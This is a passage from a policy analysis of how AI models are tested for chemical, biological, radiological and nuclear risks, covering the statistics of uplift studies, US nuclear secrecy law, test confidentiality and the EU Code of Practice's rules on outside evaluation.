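| Domain | Expert-level instruction (pass mark: 10%) | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Pass mark for that chance | Material uplift in the results table |
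|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (obtaining and moving material) | 17% | No |

All four domains passed the test of expert-level instruction, so a developer who used this test alone would have reported a dangerous capability in every domain. The main rule identified only one. The chemical and radiological figures were almost the same, at 69% and 68%, but the two domains received opposite verdicts under the main rule. The results differ because the test of instruction has no control group. It measures how good the model's explanations were, but not whether people could have written equally good plans with web search.

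The pass marks for delivering a weapon also had a large effect. The radiological mark was only 7% because attackers had used a weapon in just 3 of 42 recorded plots, while the chemical mark was 55% because they had done so in 214 of 387. The chemical plans scored 11%, which would have passed the radiological test, and the radiological plans scored 23%, which would have failed the chemical and biological ones. This method sets the highest pass mark where attackers have succeeded most often, which seems backwards for a safety test, although there is some logic in comparing plans with past attempts.

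### Does the radiological result meet the study's own rule?

The results table marks the radiological domain as showing material uplift, which requires both generative uplift (for plans written from scratch) and revisionist uplift (for revised plans). But the written results mention significant radiological uplift only for plans written from scratch, and the paper's recommendations also refer only to generative uplift. Technical experts gave the plans written from scratch an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for the revised plans, which suggests that the model helped less with revision.

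The written results therefore do not establish that the radiological domain met the rule. If the revisions fell short on either significance or size, the rule would give a verdict of no material uplift in any of the four domains. Gupta and colleagues' summary table describes the overall result as below the threshold, with radiological "slightly above".

Amazon acted on the finding anyway. It trained the model further to address the problems the study had identified and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. This was a sensible response to a possible danger, whether or not the rule strictly required it. However, a regulator comparing the verdict with another company's result would need to know the significance and size of both kinds of uplift.

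The rule can also miss an increase in danger that is spread across several stages. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 69%, the overall chance doubles to about 16%. But neither the chance at any stage nor the overall chance has risen by 10 percentage points, so on either measure the rule would find no material uplift. A gain of 10 points at a single stage would count, even though it would raise the overall chance only from about 8% to 9%. The study's separate scores for accuracy and completeness might reveal an improvement spread across stages, but the rule does not guarantee that they will.

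### Why "no significant uplift" does not mean "no uplift"

In the chemical part of Amazon's study, 45 people wrote plans from scratch with the model and 92 wrote plans without it. A standard calculation gives the smallest gap that a study of this size would detect 80% of the time:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/45 + 1/92) ≈ 0.51 standard deviations

The 1.96 comes from the usual requirement for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the aim of detecting a real effect 80% of the time. A gap of half a standard deviation is fairly large, since the average person with the model would do better than about 69% of people without it. A much smaller gap could easily go undetected.

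Correcting for multiple tests makes small effects even harder to find. If researchers make 20 comparisons and require a p-value below 0.05 for each, they should expect about one false alarm even if the model has no effect. The Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues used, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each p-value would have to be below 0.0025, and the smallest reliably detectable gap would grow to about 0.7 standard deviations.

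Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model really improves plans by 1 point, the 10% of the scale that Amazon's rule requires. After a correction for 20 comparisons, a study of this size would find the improvement significant only about 39% of the time.

Larger studies would help, but detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many participants. For the chemical domain, this would mean almost 550 people, more than Amazon's entire study had across all four domains.

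Researchers also disagree about how strict the threshold for statistical significance should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. Active Site's result for growing cells would miss this threshold even among the people who attended regularly, although it meets the conventional one. The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, which matters in ordinary science, but in a safety test, missing a real danger can be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

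Reporting the range of effects that fit the data is more informative than reporting only "no significant uplift," which hides the uncertainty. For Active Site's core tasks, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so the results fit both a model that cut success by about three quarters and one that more than doubled it.

### What differs between the studies

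The table summarises the main controlled studies. The results are from different years, and some of the models are now well behind the best available.

| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | Summer 2023 models | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Questions about creating a biological threat | GPT-4 | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
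| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Planning to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Uplift of 2.53 and 1.70 times |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 people | Laboratory procedure | OpenAI's o1 | Positive trend, but too few people |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Mid-2025 models | No significant difference on the core tasks |
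| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer-based problems | Mid-2025 models | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans in four domains | An unreleased model | Material uplift reported only in the radiological domain |

The last three studies each define "novice" differently. Amazon required participants in its biological group to have taken at least one college course in a relevant life science. Active Site set no minimum but excluded people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in certain laboratory techniques, so a biology undergraduate who had spent a summer growing cells could join Amazon's group but not Active Site's trial. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds, and 47 of the 57 had training in science or engineering and could program.

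None of these three studies shows how much a model can help trained specialists, who are the main concern at the upper thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI now have to assess. OpenAI's earlier study included experts, but it tested GPT-4, an older model.

The studies also gave participants very different amounts of time. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan, while Active Site's had up to 156 hours in the laboratory. More time could increase uplift if people learn to use the model well, or reduce it if the control group finds the same information by searching. A single score at the end cannot show which happened.

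Safeguards affect what a study measures. Active Site ran its trial with the safety classifiers off, so it tested what the models could contribute if they failed. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, so their study came closer to measuring what an ordinary user could obtain. The safeguards may have made little difference, however, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

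Results also depend heavily on how well participants use AI tools, according to the interviews behind *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Most interviewees thought that participants in a test of maximum capability should already know the tools or receive training. Access to several models can also help, because participants can use one to check another's work. Yet Active Site found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. Four hours of training may not have been enough, or the models may not have been able to help much more.

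The word "uplift" has no fixed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts RAND's broad definition, which covers any improvement in human performance from AI, with the British AI Security Institute's focus on harmful tasks. OpenAI has also used the word for changes between model versions, with no human participants. A regulator comparing two reports of "no uplift" should check that both describe an experiment with people.

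### Models change faster than trials

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies on a range of subjects and identified nine recurring problems. One is that the model may change during a study, as it did in Active Site's trial, where participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Letting people use new models is realistic, but the final result then does not describe any particular model. Keeping the original models would avoid this, but the result would go out of date sooner.

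Researchers also have to keep the control group from using AI, which gets harder as AI becomes part of search engines and everyday work. Four people in Active Site's control group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a co-author of the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what some leading biology benchmarks cost, but it took a team of four more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, while the laboratory sessions alone in Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks.

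The paper therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to test each model in between. This seems practical for models that a company can restrict after release, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested shared libraries of tasks, common rules for control groups and fixed versions of models that researchers could keep using. These would make studies easier to compare, but only if researchers published enough detail for others to use them. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were not going to be made public because of security or commercial concerns.

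### What a planning score cannot show

The experts in Amazon's study judged only written plans, and they rated each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. The researchers also told them not to penalise brief notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have added more detail with more time. This was fair to participants, who had only six hours, but the experts had to guess how much each writer knew.

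A model can also make a plan look better without making it more likely to work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing. Blind scoring does not remove this problem, because an expert who does not know a text's source may still be impressed by it. In one of Active Site's tasks, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Measuring only how quickly people made their first request would have overestimated the models' usefulness.

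Planning scores can also be too low, because a real attacker might have months to prepare and could ask the model what went wrong after each failure. Laboratory trials capture some of this process but leave out other parts of an attack. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they practised the steps as separate tasks rather than one continuous project. Its results therefore cannot show whether a model would help someone obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or complete the whole process.

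## How do secrecy and the differences between the four domains limit a shared test?

Uplift studies usually leave out some of the steps in an attack, and how much this matters depends on the weapon. In biology, a test of laboratory troubleshooting covers one of an attacker's main difficulties. A similar test of nuclear physics would miss the hardest step, getting the fissile material. A CBRN standard would therefore need four different tests, and US secrecy law severely limits who can write the nuclear one.

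### Four domains with different obstacles

The table gives a simplified comparison for a small group without a government's help.

| Domain | Main obstacle | Public knowledge | Who has the expertise | How harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Making enough of a substance and spreading it effectively | Extensive, because industry uses much of the same chemistry | Chemists in industry, universities and defence laboratories | With the amount released and the number of people exposed |
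| Biological | Laboratory skill, and obtaining or creating the organism | Extensive published research | Researchers in universities, hospitals and companies | A contagious disease can spread far beyond the first people infected |
| Radiological | Obtaining a strong radioactive source, or getting into a nuclear facility | Extensive, including much about facilities | Medical and industrial users, nuclear operators and regulators | With the strength of the material and the area it contaminates |
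| Nuclear | Obtaining weapons-usable material | Basic physics is public, but much of weapon design is secret | Mainly government weapons laboratories | One working device could destroy much of a city |

Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group without state backing. They think such a group might manage a crude device using public information, so the main barrier is access to the material, which governments guard heavily. A model that explained weapon physics perfectly might therefore change very little for an attacker without the material.

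The paper came out of workshops in 2025 that brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts, two groups with little previous contact. The experts worried most about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. They thought a model would help mainly by gathering and analysing the large amount of public information about such sites. Some pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so it is unclear how much the newest models add.

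The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that funded the workshops, reached a similar view. In its *Research Update* (2026), the Forum finds it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from the threat to facilities, and suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models. This is a good argument for spending more on security at those sites, but a developer cannot inspect a nuclear plant before each release and still has to decide what its model may do. A useful nuclear test might focus more on a model's ability to help plan attacks on infrastructure than on its scientific knowledge.

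Radiological weapons have received even less attention. The workshops covered sabotage that would release radiation from a nuclear facility but left out the strong radioactive sources kept elsewhere. Yet Amazon's researchers reported material uplift only in the radiological domain.

The obstacles to making chemical weapons may be changing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of experts to study AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI combined with automated laboratories could reduce the need for human know-how and alter the usual signs of weapons work. A chemical test written for a chatbot would miss much of this if the model could also operate laboratory equipment.

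The differences between the four domains make a single CBRN score misleading. Suppose one model scores 80% on the chemical and biological tests and 20% on the radiological and nuclear tests, while another scores 50% on all four. Both average 50%, but they would need different safeguards.

### Johns Hopkins's case for separating them

In 2024 NIST published a draft guide to the risks of generative AI that put all four domains under one heading, "CBRN Information". That June, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* urged NIST to separate them, mainly because organisations would need different measures to reduce each risk. For example, it said that AI tools for biological design were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not appearing at the same pace or scale.

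The center also objected to the word "information" as both too broad and too narrow. The word would cover general facts about a natural pathogen that add little to real danger. But it would leave out a model that could direct laboratory robots to make a pathogen, because such a model might not need to tell its user anything. The center preferred "capabilities". A tester who accepted this argument would ask fewer factual questions and set more tasks for the model to carry out.

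The center said that its expertise was in biological risks and that it was not commenting on the other three threats. Its case is therefore strongest for giving biology its own category, and weaker as a guide to how the other three should be tested. Separate domains could still share rules on repeated runs, record-keeping and statistical uncertainty, because good practice in these areas is the same for a chemistry test and a nuclear one. The threat model, tasks, baseline and threshold would have to differ by domain.

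### Why biology has most of the tests

The scale of the threat is one reason a shared test is limited. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They were most concerned about biology that could cause a pandemic, rather than chemical attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

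Biology is also easier to test. Many legitimate experiments use the same skills as dangerous ones, so testers can replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one. Many scientists can write the questions without a security clearance. For its BioTIER test of refusals, SecureBio had 15 specialists with PhD-level expertise write the prompts by hand, then had experts approve them over three rounds. It plans to add the other three domains, but it would not be able to recruit weapon designers for the nuclear part in the same way.

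As a result, tests described as CBRN are often mostly biological. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists five automated benchmarks under its CBRN heading. Four cover biology: the biological part of WMDP, ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. The fifth is the chemical part of WMDP, and Amazon added a set of chemical images. None of these covers radiological or nuclear weapons, although Amazon also uses uplift studies, which can cover them.

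A benchmark with "nuclear" in its name may not test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 151 scenarios about matters such as escalation and arms control to test which policies a model recommends to a government.

### Why few people can write a nuclear test

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the legal basis for classifying nuclear weapons information as "Restricted Data". The Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the act gives the Department of Energy authority over this information across the whole government. Only people with the right clearance can work with this information, so only they can write or grade questions that depend on it.

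US law treats certain nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment someone creates it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this "born secret" doctrine applies even if a student works the information out independently.

Combining public facts can also create a secret. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time. A court temporarily blocked the article. Zhang and Henderson think a court could well apply the same reasoning to a model's answer.

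If a developer has no staff with security clearances, its question writers may not know which combinations of public facts are sensitive, and its graders may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Even if the graders could tell, publishing the answer key would confirm to everyone else which answers were right. The legal risk is also greatest when a model answers correctly and in detail, because it may then have produced Restricted Data on the developer's own computers.

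The law is less automatic in practice than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Sharing Restricted Data carries criminal penalties only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in May 2025, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary could classify information that a private party had generated, and had to do so in writing. The department then had to publish a notice, though not the details. The code's official online text of *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) recorded further changes around July 2026, so the procedure may now be different.

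A developer might not break the law by asking its model a hard physics question, but it cannot easily find out in advance where the legal limit is. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to check their models. They argue that private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller ones will need a proper process as their models improve. The need is greatest for models with public weights, because a company cannot recall them.

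### What the National Nuclear Security Administration does

The people with the necessary clearance mostly work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the department's *AI* page, the NNSA leads the US government's tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk.

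The NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

That October, a White House memorandum (2024) set out a fuller programme. The NNSA was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including some that used Restricted Data. These facilities were to run automated evaluations and let experts question models directly. The Department of Energy had to complete its initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it. It was to test models in the form it received them and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve their performance. The memorandum also required a summary for the president at least once a year that stated whether the testing methods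 were adequate.

This is one of the most detailed public descriptions of a government CBRN test. It specifies a deadline, an approach to elicitation and who will read the results, but not the tasks or the score that would count as dangerous. AIP, a physics organisation, reported at the time that the order also assigned voluntary, unclassified testing for risks such as chemical and biological ones to NIST's AI institute, and testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. A developer could therefore have to deal with two agencies with different secrecy rules before it could describe its model's overall CBRN risk.

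More than a year later, the NNSA still lacked some of the equipment it needed. It said that limited infrastructure prevented it from evaluating models rapidly for nuclear threats in its application for the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* project, which began in December 2025. The project's budget of about $28.4 million also pays for wildfire monitoring and software for radiological emergencies. NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, though for research rather than for testing the models' dangers, so getting a company's model onto a classified computer is probably not the main difficulty.

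The NNSA's best-documented work with a developer concerns safeguards rather than capability. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that after a year of red teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development. It kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy or medicine.

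The NNSA and Anthropic could not share everything with each other, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

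Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, called the project "security theater". She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model not trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them, so the classifier serves no purpose. She is probably right that training data limits the information a model has about classified designs. But the *Progressive* case suggests that someone can reach sensitive conclusions from public sources, and current models are much better at combining sources than those of 2024. A capability test could help settle the dispute, but the result would probably be secret.

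### What the international weapons bodies have done

An OPCW expert group with 15 members from 14 countries spent 2025 studying AI. None of the 16 recommendations in its report is for a capability test of AI models, although the OPCW might seem well suited to write a chemical test because it already works with specialist laboratories in many countries.

Some of the group's recommendations come fairly close to model evaluation. It wants the OPCW to build the expertise to assess the risks of automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and develop signs that governments could use to recognise misuse. These measures would help the OPCW notice dangerous tools and warn their makers, but would not help it determine whether one model is more dangerous than another. Many of the other recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example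 to process declarations from member states or train inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done even less in public on this question. It has invited research organisations to join a project on protecting AI systems used in nuclear facilities, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. It has also agreed to help a company make the agency's unclassified publications easier to search, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*. Neither project tests whether a general-purpose model could help someone obtain material or build a weapon.

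Both bodies answer to governments that disagree on many issues, and they mainly check what states do. Neither has an obvious right to demand an unreleased model from a private company. Biological weapons have a treaty but no inspection body, so the domain with the most tests has no comparable international organisation to adopt a shared one.

### To publish or to hide

If testers publish a CBRN test, others can check that the questions are sound and the answers are correct, and can repeat the test on new models. But an attacker may learn from the questions which steps experts consider important, and the questions may leak into the training data of later models. Keeping the questions secret avoids most of these problems, but readers then have to trust the testers. Evaluators have found four partial solutions, each of which makes results harder to compare in a different way.

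Testers can publish some questions and keep others private, or share the whole set only with people they have vetted. SecureBio shares BioTIER with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request it. This lets some others repeat the test, but a developer with the questions could train a model on them, and people without access still cannot check the questions.

Comparing scores on public and private questions, as with LAB-Bench, can reveal a leak only if the private set is large enough. Suppose a model scores 80% on 80 public questions and 65% on 20 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

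√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 80 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ 12 percentage points

so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many questions of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the model had seen the public questions. Few CBRN tests have so many questions. If testers replace the ones that leak, they also lose an exact comparison with older models.

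Testers can replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, as WMDP does with its questions and Active Site did in its laboratory. Anyone can repeat such a test. It also avoids a diplomatic problem raised in the 2024 memorandum, which warned that others might mistake classified chemical and biological evaluations for work on offensive weapons and asked for safeguards against this.

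Nobody knows exactly how well the stand-in predicts performance on the dangerous task. WMDP's designers could compare their public biology questions with a more sensitive set they had withheld. For nuclear weapon design, an equivalent check would require Restricted Data. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to avoid this problem through its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which aims to develop shared threat models and evaluations without classified information by concentrating on the security of facilities and materials. That seems achievable, but two testers could still choose different stand-ins and reach different verdicts.

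A tester can keep the questions and detailed results secret and publish only a verdict or a few figures, but these can be hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's nuclear classifier had an overall accuracy of 96.2% and raised no false alarms, so the 3.8% of queries it got wrong must all have been weapons queries that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, so they must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

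Real conversations have a very different mix of harmful and harmless queries, because few are about nuclear subjects and most of those are presumably harmless. Another company's classifier could detect the same share of weapons queries but get a different overall accuracy because its test had a different mix. Anthropic did see false alarms in real use, when people were discussing news from the Middle East. It deserves credit for publishing enough figures to work out the test's mix, which readers could not have done from the 96% accuracy figure alone.

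A government can let a few testers with security clearances see everything. Of the four approaches, only this one allows direct questions about weapon design, and it could produce very good comparisons if the same team tested every company's models. However, cleared experts and secure computers are scarce, so the team might have to test fewer models or spend less time on each. Testers from another country would need permission to see the questions, and might have to write their own. Nobody outside the team could catch its mistakes, which is the objection the Federation of American Scientists raised to the classified benchmark for hacking.

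A government could combine these approaches. For example, a cleared laboratory could give 20 models both a secret nuclear test and a harmless public one, then publish only how closely the two rankings agreed. If they agreed closely, other testers could rely more on the public test without learning any secrets. The laboratory would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because developers might start training their models to do well on the public test, and its scores would then stop predicting performance on the secret one.

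## What does the law require of third-party assessment?

Developers have tested their models for CBRN risks mainly under their own policies and voluntary agreements. Legislators in the European Union and three US states have now made some of these practices law. The laws differ on whether an outsider has to test the model itself or only check that the developer followed the rules. None specifies a CBRN test or a score that counts as dangerous.

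| Law | Applies from | Does it require an outside assessor? | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Usually, before release | The model |
| EU AI Act, evaluations by the European Commission | August 2026 | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Whatever the developer chooses to ask |
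| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Whatever the developer chooses to ask |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework |

### The EU's law and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Recital 110, in the Act's introduction, mentions CBRN among the risks that need attention. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but developers and governments have not publicly agreed on any such protocol for CBRN.

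Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to prove it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, the part that covers CBRN. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so even a signatory could face questions about its tests.

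The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from a weapon's design to its use. Testing only whether a model helps beginners would therefore cover just part of the CBRN risk.

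The Code also requires each signatory to set measurable risk levels for CBRN, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. This could be stricter than the developers' own frameworks, many of which use words such as "significant" instead of numbers. But the Code treats CBRN as a single risk and does not specify whether each of the four domains needs its own levels. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose published thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, could argue that those thresholds are enough. The Commission could reasonably reply that a chemical or biological threshold cannot show whether a radiological risk is acceptable.

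### How signatories must test their models

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to describe how each risk could lead to harm, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Appendix 3 of the safety chapter contains the rules for the tests.

The tests must have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate for the conditions the testers chose. A company can show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, graders who do not know which group produced an answer, and steps to keep test questions out of the training data. Many uplift studies have been too small to detect even fairly large effects, but the Code sets no minimum sample size.

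A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. One way to show this is to document how the test differs from the real world. A company that relied on multiple-choice questions could acknowledge that the questions don't test laboratory skill, but the Commission would still have to judge whether they were a good enough substitute.

Results must also be reproducible, so that others can repeat the test and get consistent results. A company can meet this requirement without publishing its questions by sending its data and code through a secure channel to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This suits CBRN testing, where publishing a test can help an attacker.

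The rules on elicitation require testers to match the abilities of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If the attacker is a beginner working alone, testers might need only good prompts and ordinary tools. If it is a well-funded team, they might have to train the model further, because the team could do so too. This principle is sound, and close to the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024. Its weakness is that a company can reduce the work required by writing scenarios with weaker attackers. Testers must also match how people will use the model. For example, they should give the model access to laboratory software if the company plans to connect it to such software.

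Testing teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests that a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method can indicate this. Teams must also have enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

Evaluators also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 business days to test GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, from receiving access to delivering its final report. That does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI's own teams may have had longer. Twenty days is enough for most benchmarks but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. The Code allows for this by requiring that the time suit the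 method, but a company could avoid the delay by choosing a quicker method.

### When an outsider must test the model

As well as doing its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They follow the same rules in Appendix 3 as the signatory's own team, so they judge what the model can do, not just whether the signatory kept its promises.

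The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not specify how much paid work would make an evaluator financially dependent. It also does not require a separate expert for each domain, so it is unclear whether a team that specialises in biology is qualified to evaluate the whole CBRN risk.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the Code does not explain what level of access is appropriate in practice. The Code gives examples, such as access to a model's internal calculations and its written reasoning, but how much of this an evaluator receives depends on what is "adequate" for the test.

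A company can release a model without outside testing in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risk the company can treat as acceptable. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. The company can disregard minor capability gains that do not materially add to the risk.

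This exception is reasonable for a small update, because repeating the full process would take up scarce experts' time for little benefit. But it depends heavily on benchmarks, which often cannot detect small improvements. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3 percentage points. The Code requires companies to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but it does not specify how wide. If both models score near the maximum, equal scores would not show that they are equally safe. The Code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, but the company is the first to judge which benchmarks qualify.

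Small increases could also add up. Suppose a model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and each of the next five models scores 3 points higher than the one before. Each step is small, but the last model scores 75%. A company allowed to compare each model only with its predecessor might avoid outside testing for all five. The Code does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one. The safest reading is that it cannot, because a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment.

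The other exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter most for nuclear weapons, because few people outside government laboratories could do the evaluation.

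Whichever exception a company uses, it must justify its choice to the AI Office. The Code also requires companies, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, but they can if publication would materially increase the risk. An outside team could use this access to run the same CBRN test on several companies' models and compare the results, which company reports rarely allow.

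### What the Code leaves open

The Code accepts almost every kind of CBRN test, including benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies, simulations and harmless substitutes for classified tasks. It also requires open-ended testing, so a fixed set of questions would not be enough. But it does not specify which questions to ask, which comparison group to use or what result should stop a release.

Instead, it requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best available. Developers therefore have to exceed a standard based on their own consensus. This lets the rules keep up with new tests without a change in the law, which helps because benchmarks go out of date within a year or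 two. This definition works less well when developers have not reached a consensus, as with CBRN. Two companies could choose very different tests, and each could make a good case that its own was state of the art.

A regulator will at least be able to see those differences. A signatory must normally give the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. The report must include every relevant evaluation result, the scoring, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit most of the report up to 15 business days after the release.

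The report can omit information only where national security law requires it. For example, American secrecy law might prevent a company from sending the AI Office some results of nuclear capability evaluations. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to tell whether two companies' results differ because of their models or their methods when outsiders cannot, but it still could not convert one company's score into another's.

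### What the Commission can do itself

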